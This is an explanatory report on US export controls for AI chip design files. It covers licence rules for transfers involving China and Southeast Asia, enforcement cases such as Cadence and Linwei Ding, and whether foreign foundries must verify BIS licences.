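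However, the Taiwanese company needs a licence before it sends the files on to Dongguan, and the licence would be hard to get. A board maker doesn't need a processor's layout to make a board, so a request for the layout should itself make the company suspicious. If the designer sent the files to Taiwan knowing that the company would forward them without a licence, the designer would be breaking the rules too. After an unlicensed transfer, anyone who knowingly uses the files or passes them on risks breaching General Prohibition 10.

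The general licence would not have covered this transfer at an earlier date either. In mid-2024, it could have covered controlled test data for a Taiwanese-owned plant in Dongguan, but not for a Chinese-owned one. The activities it listed were integration, mounting, inspection, testing, quality assurance and distribution, and making bare circuit boards is not clearly one of them.

Real handovers are often less clear-cut, because one package file may contain the contact positions, the interposer layout and the test limits. The assembler can avoid much of the doubt by giving the board maker a separate drawing with only what the board needs. This takes some engineering time, but it is easier than arguing that the whole file is uncontrolled. It also limits what can leak if the board maker is careless.

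### Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil

Companies that move assembly out of China often look to Southeast Asia, where Malaysia and Singapore already have many packaging and test plants. Since 19 November 2026, sending advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil has required a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement also covers related software and technology, although the bureau's summary of the rule mentions only semiconductors. Sending a layout file for a controlled advanced chip to Penang, Malaysia, can therefore require a licence, but sending the package drawing from the example above still would not.

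The rule has an exception for ultimate consignees and end users that are headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, provided the exporter files monthly reports. A US chip company could use it to send controlled test data to its own subsidiary in Penang without a licence. The exception does not cover a Malaysian-owned contractor there, even if all the contractor's customers are American.

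That contractor may be able to use ACM instead. The exception's February 2025 wording excludes Macau and D:5 destinations but none of the five countries, and a private packaging firm working on chips for customers outside China is the sort of user it describes. The five-country requirement came later, so the contractor's customer should check the current text before relying on the exception.

Chinese suppliers gain little from opening factories in Southeast Asia if their work involves handling the processors. A Chinese-owned factory in Thailand that mounts controlled accelerators on boards must first receive them, and shipping them there now needs a licence because of the country. It already needed one because the factory's owner is headquartered in China. BIS interprets the headquarters control as also covering hardware shipped on a Chinese company's behalf. Holland & Knight quote its view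 that the control applies if such a company is the direct or indirect purchaser, even when the chips go to someone else. A factory that makes only bare boards from uncontrolled drawings avoids most of these problems, whether it is in Thailand or Dongguan.

The five additions raise the number of countries where advanced chips generally need a licence, regardless of the end user, from about 40 to about 45, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The Secretary of Commerce can add more after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS has also warned that governments tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the US export control system. A supplier choosing a site for a new packaging plant therefore has to consider how the country's government enforces the rules, as well as whether the country is on the list today.

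## What evidence is there that chip specifications reached China unlawfully?

Cadence Design Systems, a California company, has admitted unlawfully supplying US chip design technology to a Chinese military university for about five years. It supplied EDA software, specialised hardware to run the software, and ready-made circuit designs. There is much weaker evidence that anyone has sent the specification of an advanced AI chip to a Chinese component maker that is not allowed to receive it, and none of the cases below shows this happening.

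Some of these cases involve unlicensed exports and others involve theft. A company can break export rules by exporting its own data without a licence, while stealing data is a crime even if the file never leaves California. Someone who steals a controlled layout and carries it to Shanghai may have committed both offences, but prosecutors would have to prove each one separately.

The strength of the evidence also varies between cases. An admission in a settlement or guilty plea is strong evidence, while an indictment contains only what prosecutors allege. BIS can also suspend a company's exports based on its own findings, before any trial.

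| US case | Data | Status | Did it reach China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | Chip design tools and circuit designs | Company admitted it | Yes |
| 3D Systems | Drawings of aerospace parts and military electronics | Company admitted it to BIS | Yes |
| Quicksilver and two other firms | Drawings of satellite, rocket and defence parts | BIS finding, no trial | Yes, according to BIS |
| Linwei Ding | Google documents on AI chips and systems | Jury convicted him of theft; judge overturned the espionage verdict | No proof that a Chinese company received it |
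| Chenguang Gong | Files on missile detection | Gong pleaded guilty to theft | The theft plea does not establish it |

### Cadence and the customer with two names

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha answers to China's Central Military Commission. In February 2015, the United States put it on the Entity List for using US parts in its TianHe supercomputers, which US officials believed were used for nuclear weapons work. Sending the university anything subject to the EAR then required a licence. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary had been selling to the university since 2002, calling it Central South CAD Center (CSCC), and continued to do so after the listing.

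The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* lists 56 sales and loans to CSCC between September 2015 and September 2020, worth $45.3 million. Hardware for testing chip designs made up about $32 million of that and software $2.6 million. The remaining $10.8 million was design technology that the industry calls "IP", meaning ready-made circuit blocks that engineers can put into a new chip.

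Those blocks are the closest thing in the case to a chip specification. BIS classified them under 3E991, a less sensitive tier of design technology that normally needs no licence for China. Cadence could generally have sold the same blocks to a Chinese chip designer that wasn't on any list, so these exports were unlawful because of who the customer was.

The same was largely true of the software. In May 2025 the US government did briefly restrict sales of EDA software to China more broadly, through letters to the main vendors. It withdrew the restrictions on 2 July, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025).

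In the US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025), Cadence admitted that employees in China installed hardware on the university's campus and emailed software licence keys to university addresses. University staff also downloaded software and circuit designs directly from Cadence's portals. Cadence's customer database gave CSCC's address as 54 Beiya Road, Changsha, which doesn't exist, but the university has a building at 54 Deya Road.

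Some Cadence employees hid the customer's connection to the university. The US Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* reports that in May 2015 the company's head of sales in China told colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". It also reports that in 2019 an employee had a weekly email recalled and reissued without its reference to the Chinese military.

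But warning signs also reached staff outside the China office. In 2016 a regional vice president told a more senior colleague that CSCC designed chips for TianHe. Until 2019 the whole company had one export control officer. In January 2019 Cadence asked CSCC for a written assurance that no prohibited user was involved, and it continued exporting to CSCC for another 20 months. In April 2020 a credit manager reported finding "literally nothing" about CSCC in English, and a colleague had found nothing in Chinese. Cadence exported another $15.6 million to CSCC after that exchange.

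Cadence's US lawyers found the connection in September 2020, when a change to the rules on military customers led them to check more thoroughly. They stopped sales to CSCC. Cadence then agreed to transfer CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer that supplied processors for TianHe and relied on foreign foundries to make its chips. Phytium wasn't yet on the Entity List, and Cadence had confirmed that it was a separate legal entity. But CSCC and Phytium shared personnel, and some Cadence employees regarded them as "the same customer".

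Between November 2020 and February 2021, Cadence transferred software and circuit designs to Phytium. This broke General Prohibition 10, because Cadence had reason to know that the original exports to CSCC had been unlawful. Transferring the circuit designs did not require a shipment across a border. An engineering director described it as moving the customer's records in Cadence's system from CSCC to Phytium and replacing the contacts. Cadence stopped dealing with Phytium on 31 March 2021, before it had moved any hardware and about a week before the United States put Phytium on the Entity List.

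Gaps in Cadence's systems also let Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC and the Russian chipmaker Mikron download software after the United States had listed them. Most of those downloads were of little use because the companies did not receive the licence keys.

In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy to violate export controls, with a fine of $72.5 million, forfeiture of $45.3 million and three years' probation. The plea needed a judge's approval, but the company also admitted the 56 exports and two further violations involving Phytium in a separate settlement with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), described in *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025). The Justice Department and BIS credited some payments against each other, so the combined total was just over $140 million. The Justice Department's press release reports at least 59 exports,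 while the plea agreement and the BIS order both give 56.

The case is very good evidence that design technology reached a Chinese military customer through an alias and then a closely linked company. Cadence supplied tools and building blocks, which the university and Phytium used to make their own designs, so the case is not evidence that the customer received another company's chip. A 2019 sales document mentions supporting CSCC on a "7nm project", so at least some of the work involved a fairly advanced manufacturing process.

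### Drawings sent out for a price

A factory needs to see a part's design before it can quote a price, so buyers often send drawings to companies that never get the order. 3D Systems, a 3D-printing company in South Carolina, broke US export law at the quoting stage through Quickparts, its made-to-order parts business.

When a US customer asked for a quote, Quickparts emailed the request and the technical drawings to its own office in China for pricing. The Bureau of Industry and Security treated those emails as exports of technology, whether or not anyone in China made the part and even though the recipients were colleagues in a subsidiary.

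Export Compliance Daily's *US Fines 3D Printing Company for Illegal Tech Exports, Including to China* (2023) reports that the drawings emailed to an office in Guangzhou covered military electronics and items for producing and repairing spacecraft. They were unrelated to AI chips. Some of the emails dated from 2015, and the government learned of the exports through a Quickparts customer.

3D Systems settled in February 2023. It admitted to the Bureau of Industry and Security the conduct behind 19 alleged violations, though these also included exports of metal powder to China and technology to Germany, and poor record-keeping. The company agreed to pay $2.77 million to the Commerce Department and $20 million to the State Department. It also agreed to pay up to $4.54 million over claims that it had mishandled technical data from NASA and Defense Department contracts, according to the US Department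 of Justice.

In June 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accused Quicksilver Manufacturing, Rapid Cut and US Prototype of sending China drawings for 3D-printing satellite, rocket and defence prototypes, and suspended their export privileges for 180 days (*Temporary Denial Order Issued for Illegal Export*, 2022). BIS issued this first order without hearing from the companies, renewed it in December 2022 and requested another renewal in May 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). The order is therefore weaker evidence than the 3D Systems admission, although the alleged conduct is much the same.

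Chip specifications could be exported unlawfully in the same way. Suppose a server company wants quotes from five board makers in China and sends each of them the complete package file because nobody has prepared a shorter one. If the file includes controlled parts of the interposer layout, the company has made five unlawful exports, even if nobody intended to leak anything, and the four factories that don't get the contract still have the file. No public evidence shows that this has happened with an AI accelerator, but the 3D Systems case shows how easily a routine request for a quote can break the law.

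### Engineers who took files with them

The case involving the most relevant data is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google from 2019 to the start of 2024. Google designs its own AI accelerators, called tensor processing units (TPUs). The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) accuses Ding of taking internal specifications and implementation details for the four main parts of the TPU, including its interface to high-bandwidth memory and the links that connect it to other TPUs. It also accuses him of taking documents on complete TPU and GPU systems, the software that runs them and a custom network card.

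These are chip specifications, and a competitor could learn a lot from them. Prosecutors said the chip documents covered architecture and internal design, but there is no sign that Ding had the finished layout a foundry would need. He worked on software for Google's data centres, and his job gave him access to the hardware documents.

Ding copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. According to the indictment, he uploaded more than 1,000 files this way between May 2022 and May 2023. Less than a month after he began, the head of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered him the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had founded and was running his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He did not tell Google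 about either company.

Google first noticed the uploads in December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. At the end of the month, Google learned that he had pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. Only then did it search his network history and find the earlier uploads. It also found that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office door while he was away. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

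In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires intending to benefit a foreign government or knowing that the theft will benefit one. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* cites trial evidence that he meant to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government. He had also applied for a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai.

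In June, Judge Vince Chhabria found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports. In August he acquitted Ding of espionage. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his view that the evidence "merely suggested" a later plan to make money from the Chinese government. Prosecutors had to prove Ding's intent during the period of the thefts, which ended in April 2023, but their best evidence came from that autumn.

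Ding's theft convictions stand. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Chhabria called his conduct a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property" and sentenced him on 1 September to just under a year in prison. The Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling.

The public evidence doesn't show whether any of the data reached a Chinese company. Ding was in China from October 2022 to March 2023, partway through the period when he was copying files, and he could presumably have opened them there. At trial, prosecutors said that he copied more documents when potential investors asked for technical details. His lawyer replied that Ding "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). The defence also argued that more than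 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue. The jury didn't have to decide whether anyone in China had received the documents, because taking them was enough for theft, and the indictment didn't charge an export violation.

US sanctions have not settled this either. In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three companies linked to it. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) quotes the department's finding that Zhisuan "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from, significant theft of trade secrets". This is an executive finding, and the word "or" means it could cover a company that benefitted from theft without ever holding the files. China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions.

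MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The indictment alleges that Ding signed an agreement giving a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of Zhisuan in return for capital.

Other prosecutions of engineers also don't prove that anyone in China obtained the stolen trade secrets. Chenguang Gong, a dual citizen of the United States and China, transferred more than 3,600 files from his employer, a company near Los Angeles. He pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets, admitted taking technology for detecting missile launches, and received a 46-month sentence, the US Department of Justice announced.

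Cases outside the United States have mostly involved secrets about how to manufacture chips rather than the designs of particular chips. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for leaking memory production technology to CXMT, a Chinese memory maker. That summer Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people over secrets from TSMC's 2-nanometre process, but they said Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment supplier, stood to gain. A Dutch court jailed a former engineer at ASML, which makes lithography machines, for passing chipmaking information to Russia. Only the Korean case supports the claim that chip secrets went to China, though the Taiwanese case illustrates that a foundry's own suppliers can have a commercial reason to want its data.

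### Did the data pass through a third country?

The admitted transfers to China didn't depend on a middleman in a third country. 3D Systems emailed drawings from the United States to its Chinese office, and its exports to Germany were separate violations. Cadence's staff dealt directly with the university. Cadence's plea agreement refers to "exports or reexports" of software and circuit designs, so some of the files may have come from outside the United States. A senior sales manager also worked for Cadence's Singapore subsidiary, but that alone doesn't show that files passed through Singapore.

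None of these cases documents a transfer like the example in the previous section, in which a Taiwanese assembler forwards files from a California designer to a board maker in Dongguan. The law clearly covers such a transfer. In the best-known case involving a Taiwanese foundry, TSMC made chips for the Chinese designer Sophgo that ended up in Huawei processors, so the design data left China rather than entering it.

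Examples of smuggled hardware are easier to find. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* mentions a chip-smuggling investigation in which Taiwanese prosecutors detained an Nvidia employee, and US charges against Super Micro's co-founder over server exports to China. These cases involve finished products, although people sometimes cite such cases as proof that chip technology is leaking. A company that buys a smuggled server can train a model on it the same week, but it would have to reverse-engineer the processors to get their layout.

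### Why the public record is so thin

In every case where the manner of discovery is known, someone close to the data brought the problem to light. Cadence's lawyers found the CSCC problem more than five years after the university's listing. Google monitors data transfers but took about 19 months to discover Ding's first uploads, and it looked for them only after he had made a more obvious mistake. A customer brought the 3D Systems case to light. None of these cases is reported to have been discovered through a customs inspection.

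Unlawful transfers of chip specifications are harder to detect than smuggled servers. A smuggled server needs a buyer, a shipping document and air transport, and the seller may notice that it never reached its stated destination. Copying a file leaves the original in place. When a supplier is entitled to some of a customer's drawings, an email that includes an unauthorised drawing looks like any other, and encryption hides its contents from anyone watching the network.

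Once a file is in China, the sender can rarely see where it goes next. A board maker can pass it to a local subcontractor without using any system outside the country. Even in the Cadence case, where the seller was a US company with a Chinese subsidiary, the Justice Department complained that Cadence had not taken the initiative to arrange interviews with certain employees in China. Investigators would presumably have a harder time with an independent factory in Dongguan.

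The people who know about an unlawful transfer have little reason to report it. A sender that discovers a mistake can choose whether to tell BIS, but doing so means admitting a violation. Cases that end in a private warning don't add to the public record. A Chinese supplier that received too much has even less reason to report it. Misuse might become obvious if someone sold a close copy of the chip, but an engineer who only studies the memory interface produces nothing that can be compared with the original.

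The absence of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that such transfers are rare. A better reason to think they are rare is that component makers don't need a processor's RTL or full layout. Package files that mix harmless and controlled data are a more plausible risk. If one has gone to the wrong factory, it was probably sent in a request for a quote, as in the Quickparts case, rather than uploaded secretly, as in Ding's, and the people involved may not have realised they needed a licence.

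## Why does design data leaving China need a US licence?

The licence requirement lets the United States decide, before any chips exist to send back to China, whether a foreign foundry may make an advanced Chinese-designed chip. Export controls usually restrict what can be sent to a country, but this one limits a Chinese company's ability to send its own work abroad. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls* (2022) described controls on foreign-made items shipped from China as "novel".

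The wording has changed since 2022. Read literally, the June 2026 version doesn't apply to files going to Taiwan or South Korea, where the leading foundries outside China are based. BIS probably didn't intend that, but the text is ambiguous.

### What the 2022 rule required

In the earlier example, a Shanghai company used US EDA software to design an accelerator above the 3A090 thresholds and wants a Taiwanese foundry to make it. From 21 October 2022, when the related foreign direct product rule (§ 734.9(h)) took effect, the company needed a BIS licence to send the design files. The requirement covered only files that met all of its conditions, although other export rules could still apply to the rest.

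The requirement covered design technology only for chips powerful enough to meet the control thresholds. The same engineers could use the same software to design a car-camera chip well below those thresholds and send the layout abroad without this licence.

The technology's developer had to be a company headquartered in China. If a German carmaker's engineers had designed the accelerator at a branch office in Shanghai, the developer would have been German. The answer would be less clear if the Shanghai office were a separate company with its own management, because that company might itself count as headquartered in China.

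The layout also had to be the direct product of certain software subject to the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Prohibition No. 3*, guidance from the earlier Huawei controls, had already treated "a semiconductor design" as a foreign-produced item that could meet such a test. A company that used only Chinese EDA software with no controlled US content would have been outside the requirement. It is less clear whether the requirement applies if engineers draw the layout with Chinese software and use a US program only for the final checks. The US program didn't draw the shapes in the file, but the engineers may have changed many of them to fix errors it found.

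This licence was required only if the technology was for production. Design files sent to a foundry clearly meet that condition. If the company sends an architecture document for the same chip to a foreign university for comment, nobody will manufacture anything from it, so the company could argue that it didn't need this licence.

Finally, the file had to leave China for this licence requirement to apply. If the Shanghai company had given its layout to a foundry in Shanghai, that would not have been an export. A separate control on transfers within China could still require a US licence, though BIS has little means of enforcing it between two Chinese companies. The exemption for deemed reexports also applies, so a Taiwanese engineer working in the Shanghai office can read the layout there without a US licence.

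This last condition leaves a gap. If the company's Singapore subsidiary designs the accelerator and sends the layout to Taiwan from Singapore, the layout can be subject to the EAR because the subsidiary has a Chinese parent, but it hasn't been exported from China. The foundry still has to follow the separate rules on making and shipping the chip.

### The reason BIS gave

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the licence requirement by citing the "historical precedent of chips designed by PRC entities being diverted" to support China's military modernisation, though it gave no example. It saw an inherent risk that the same would happen with more advanced chips.

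The most likely precedent is the case of Phytium, a Chinese chip designer to which Cadence unlawfully transferred software and circuit designs in 2020 and 2021. Nakashima and Shih reported in *China Builds Advanced Weapons Systems Using American Chip Technology* (Washington Post, 2021) that Phytium's chips powered a supercomputer at a secretive military facility in southwest China. The computer simulated the heat and drag on hypersonic vehicles, which could become missiles aimed at Taiwan or a US aircraft carrier.

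The story also described an aerodynamics research centre in Mianyang (CARDC), which has been on the Entity List since 1999. University of Colorado Boulder's *CNSI Director Weighs In on China's Use of Supercomputers* (2021) cites former US officials and US and Australian researchers as saying the centre was heavily involved in hypersonic weapons research. CARDC's director was a major general. Eric Lee, a researcher at the Project 2049 Institute, a think tank near Washington, said that Phytium behaved like an independent commercial company but that most of its executives were former officers from the National University of Defense Technology.

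That same week, the United States put Phytium, four national supercomputing centres and two other chip organisations on the Entity List (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2021). In *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021), the U.S. Department of Commerce said it listed them because they helped to build supercomputers that served the Chinese military, the country's "destabilizing military modernization efforts" or its programmes for weapons of mass destruction.

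There is good evidence that Phytium relied on TSMC. Caixin Global's *U.S. Adds 7 Chinese Supercomputing Companies to Export Ban List* (2021) cited an unnamed source who told Bloomberg that being on the list would not stop Phytium from buying from TSMC. South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war* then reported that TSMC was said to have suspended Phytium's orders, leaving Phytium to supply servers from a stockpile of 7-nanometre chips. Alchip, a Taipei company that had been designing chips for Phytium, lost a quarter of its market value after the US added Phytium to the list.

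Cadence admitted transferring US software to Phytium, but the transfers began in November 2020, so they don't show which programs Phytium had used earlier to design the chips in the military computer.

Public evidence for the weapons work is weaker, because it comes from a newspaper investigation and a US government finding. The finding covers seven organisations and uses "and/or", so it doesn't specify what each of them did. The government didn't publish the underlying intelligence. Phytium's background and the detail in the Post's reporting make the account credible, but no public evidence proves that chips from a particular TSMC order went into the military computer.

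"Diverted" may also be the wrong word, because it suggests that someone sent goods to a buyer other than the declared one. Phytium was TSMC's customer and could sell the finished chips in China, and the public accounts don't show that it lied to TSMC about where they would go. BIS may have had other cases in mind, or may have used the word for any chip that came back to China and ended up in military hands.

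The 2022 licence requirement would probably not have applied to Phytium's chips, because its main products were general-purpose server processors, which perform far fewer of the operations counted by the 3A090 formula than an AI accelerator does. In the same rule, BIS restricted Phytium by name, placing it among the 28 organisations under the Footnote 4 restrictions. These could apply to foreign-made chips below the thresholds, which the 2021 listing alone had generally not covered.

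Phytium is therefore a reason to worry about foreign foundries working for designers with military ties, but it doesn't by itself justify requiring a licence for every Chinese designer, including start-ups with no such ties. BIS argued more broadly that China deliberately removes barriers between civilian and military industry, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell what an item is for. If that is right, checking only known military suppliers would miss others. The drawback is that an ordinary commercial designer has to apply because of where its head office is.

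### From the 2022 wording to the current text

BIS first widened its China chip controls in January 2023, when it extended them to Macau. LexBlog's *BIS Includes Macau Under Semiconductor Export Controls Implemented Against China* (2023) says BIS saw a potential risk of goods being diverted from Macau to the mainland.

The larger change took effect on 17 November 2023. Mondaq's *Overview Of BIS's Interim Final Rules* (2023) explains that the licence requirement for exported design technology now covered developers if they or their ultimate parent were headquartered in Macau or any D:5 country, such as Russia or Iran.

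The requirement is in § 742.6(a)(6)(ii) of the EAR. This is how the 2022 version compares with the text of 8 June 2026 in eCFR's *Regional stability*:

| Condition | October 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the export starts | China | Macau or a D:5 country |
| Who developed the technology | A company headquartered in China | A company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or with its ultimate parent there |
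| Software used | Certain software subject to the EAR | Software subject to the EAR, as § 734.9(h) specifies |
| Purpose | Producing controlled advanced chips, or computers and assemblies containing them | The same, plus equivalent products under other control list entries |
| Destination | Anywhere | Anywhere "excluding any destination also specified in Country Groups A:5 or A:6" |

The last line excludes countries in groups A:5 and A:6, which the United States treats more favourably in its export rules. South Korea is in A:5 and Taiwan is in A:6. If the exclusion means what it appears to mean, the Shanghai company can send its layout to either without this licence.

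But "also" suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was thinking of countries that belong to two groups. Cyprus is one such country. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) lists it among the D:5 countries, and BIS's *The Export Administration Regulations; Editorial Revisions, Clarifications, and Corrections* records its addition to A:6. The paragraph uses "destination" for both where a file comes from and where it goes, so BIS may have meant to exempt only files that start in Cyprus. Almost the same phrase appears a few lines later in the regulation, after a list of country groups, where it makes sense.

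We think BIS more likely intended the narrower exemption, because a licence requirement for Chinese designs going to foreign foundries would achieve very little if it left out Taiwan and South Korea. Still, a company can reasonably expect to rely on a regulation's wording, and the literal reading isn't absurd, since BIS already trusts companies in these countries with other controlled technology. A designer or foundry with an actual order would be wise to ask BIS.

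This ambiguity mattered less on paper for a while after January 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule reorganised the surrounding paragraphs. The rule's worldwide licence requirement also covered technology for the most powerful chips, even if it was going to Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced that requirement and has now removed it, so it no longer provides a second basis for requiring a licence to send a file from Shanghai to Taiwan.

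The November 2026 rule probably did not change the wording on exports from China. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes amendments to the next paragraph of § 742.6, and Morrison Foerster and Holland & Knight do not list a change to this requirement among the main ones. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) identifies foreign manufacture of Chinese-designed chips as one of three routes to computing power that the new rule restricts. The rule restricts this route mainly at the foundry, by making it harder to treat a chip as uncontrolled and by requiring licences for some chips because of who designed them. The finished chips may therefore need a licence to leave the foundry, even if the design files can reach Taiwan without one.

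### Who applies, and what are the chances?

The company that sends the file from China, normally the Chinese designer, is responsible for the licence. It can apply to BIS directly or through an authorised agent in the United States. This is awkward because the company has to tell a foreign government about an unreleased chip and its customers in order to send out its own work.

In 2022, BIS reviewed most applications under the new controls with a presumption of denial, so approval was unlikely. Under the June 2026 text, BIS applies the standards in § 744.23(d), in the part of the EAR that covers end uses and end users. If that section doesn't apply and no other licence is needed under that part, BIS decides case by case.

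According to Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024), BIS presumes denial of licence applications for destinations in Macau and D:5 countries, and for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent there. It presumes approval for end users headquartered in the United States or an A:5 or A:6 country, subject to a condition on majority ownership.

A Chinese designer's order in Taiwan fits both descriptions, because the Taiwanese foundry will use the layout but the Chinese company will own the chips. Since BIS created the licence to stop chips from coming back to China, it would presumably base its decision on who will use the chips rather than on the foundry. The Shanghai company would then face a presumption of denial if it wanted the accelerators for a data centre in China. It would have a better case if all the chips were going to a customer in Germany, though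 it would have to convince BIS that they would stay there.

In January 2026, BIS adopted a more generous policy that allows case-by-case review for finished chips going to China if their TPP is below 21,000 and their total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, qualifies. The policy doesn't help Chinese companies that want their own designs made abroad. A Chinese start-up whose design has a TPP of 12,000 could therefore have a better chance of buying the faster American chip than of getting permission to have its own made in Taiwan. This makes commercial sense for the United States, but it is hard to explain by the military risk of the chip alone.

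BIS is not publicly known to have granted a licence for export from China. This is weak evidence that it has never done so, because US law generally keeps information from licence applications confidential. There may also have been few applications. A designer can avoid the requirement by keeping its chip below the thresholds or using a Chinese foundry, and a designer that expects a refusal has little reason to show BIS its plans.

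### Permits under Chinese law

China has its own controls on technology exports, which apply whether or not anyone used US software to develop the technology. Their main purpose is to protect China's security and keep valuable know-how from foreign competitors, whereas the US licence requirement is meant to stop the finished chips from helping China's military.

China's technology-export regulations divide technology into three classes. Companies may not export prohibited technology, need a permit from the commerce authorities to export restricted technology, and only have to register the contract for freely exportable technology. The commerce and science ministries publish a catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies.

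The catalogue has restricted some chip design techniques, such as those for cryptographic chips, but as of its July 2025 revision it had no general entry for AI accelerators. An ordinary accelerator layout is therefore probably not restricted, although an encryption block inside the chip might be. It is also debatable whether a designer exports technology under these regulations when it sends a foundry files for a single manufacturing job and keeps all the rights.

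China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, separately covers military and dual-use items and related technical data. A design with a controlled military use could therefore need a permit even if it isn't in the catalogue.

A Shanghai designer could comply fully with Chinese law and show the Taiwanese foundry a valid contract registration from the local commerce authority, but the foundry could not tell from that registration whether BIS had approved the export.

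## What must a foreign supplier check, and is the check a legal duty?

A foundry outside China has no general legal duty to confirm that BIS licensed the design files a Chinese customer sends it. BIS has only advised it to consider doing so. But the foundry breaks US law by working with the files if their export needed a licence, the designer had none, and the foundry knew this or was aware of a high probability of it. Not checking is therefore risky, especially if something about the order looks suspicious.

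### The 2022 advice and the 2025 guidance

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave its 2022 advice in the preamble to the chip rule, which explains the changes to the regulations but isn't part of them. On 13 May 2025, BIS issued guidance on Chinese-designed chips in which it asked for more, and from many more companies:

| | October 2022 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who should check | Companies outside China that receive controlled design technology from it | Anyone, anywhere, who plans to deal with a Chinese controlled advanced chip |
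| Wording | "should consider confirming" | "should confirm with its supplier" |
| What to confirm | That BIS licensed the technology's export from China | That BIS authorised the transfer of production technology to the chip's manufacturer, and the transfer of the chip from the manufacturer |
| When | Not specified | Before dealing with the chip |

The foundry in the 2022 advice deals with the designer directly and can ask about a file it is about to receive. Under the 2025 guidance, a buyer has to find out about a transfer between two other companies, perhaps years earlier. If Huawei designed the chip and a factory in China made it, a data centre in Malaysia would have to ask whether BIS had licensed Huawei to give the factory the design file. Huawei seems very unlikely to produce such a licence, so telling buyers they "should confirm" there was one is close to telling them not to buy its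 chips.

Failing to check is not itself a violation under either text. The licence requirement, in the eCFR's June 2026 version, applies to the export from China and doesn't oblige the recipient to verify anything. The recipient's legal risk comes from General Prohibition 10 (GP10).

### How a missing licence becomes the foundry's problem

GP10 prohibits many dealings with an item when a person knows that an export violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. BIS's *General prohibitions and determination of applicability* includes buying, selling, financing, storing, using, transporting and forwarding the item among these dealings. No licence exception applies. A parallel provision in BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures* also covers negotiations to facilitate any of them, so a foundry could violate that provision while still discussing a price. BIS's *Activities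 involving items that may have been illegally exported* states explicitly, in a section on Libya, that the ban also binds foreigners.

For a foundry with a Chinese customer, the argument from a missing licence to a violation runs as follows:

1. The design files are subject to the EAR.
2. The designer needed a BIS licence to send them.
3. The designer didn't have one.
4. The foundry knows this, or is aware of a high probability of it.
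5. The foundry uses the files, stores them or deals with them in another prohibited way.

In the 2022 preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that if nobody had obtained a required licence, GP10 would prohibit anyone from taking "any further action" with the technology. This summary omits the regulation's knowledge requirement and replaces its list of specific activities with a phrase that covers any activity.

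The difference matters less for the listed activities than for knowledge, because a foundry can hardly make a chip without storing and using its layout. Under the list, a foundry that discovers the problem late may not keep storing the files or "dispose of" them, and sending them back to Shanghai would be another transfer. *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) explains that companies in this position must stop and seek a waiver from BIS's enforcement office.

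Whether the files are subject to the EAR usually depends on which EDA software the designer used. A foundry is fairly well placed to judge this, because it supplies customers with design kits made for particular programs.

It is less certain that the designer needed a licence. If the foundry is in Taiwan or South Korea, the wording on exports from China may exempt the transfer, although BIS probably didn't intend that. If both companies are in China, the May 2025 guidance relies partly on a paragraph that then contained the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement. BIS said on the day it issued the guidance that it would not enforce that requirement.

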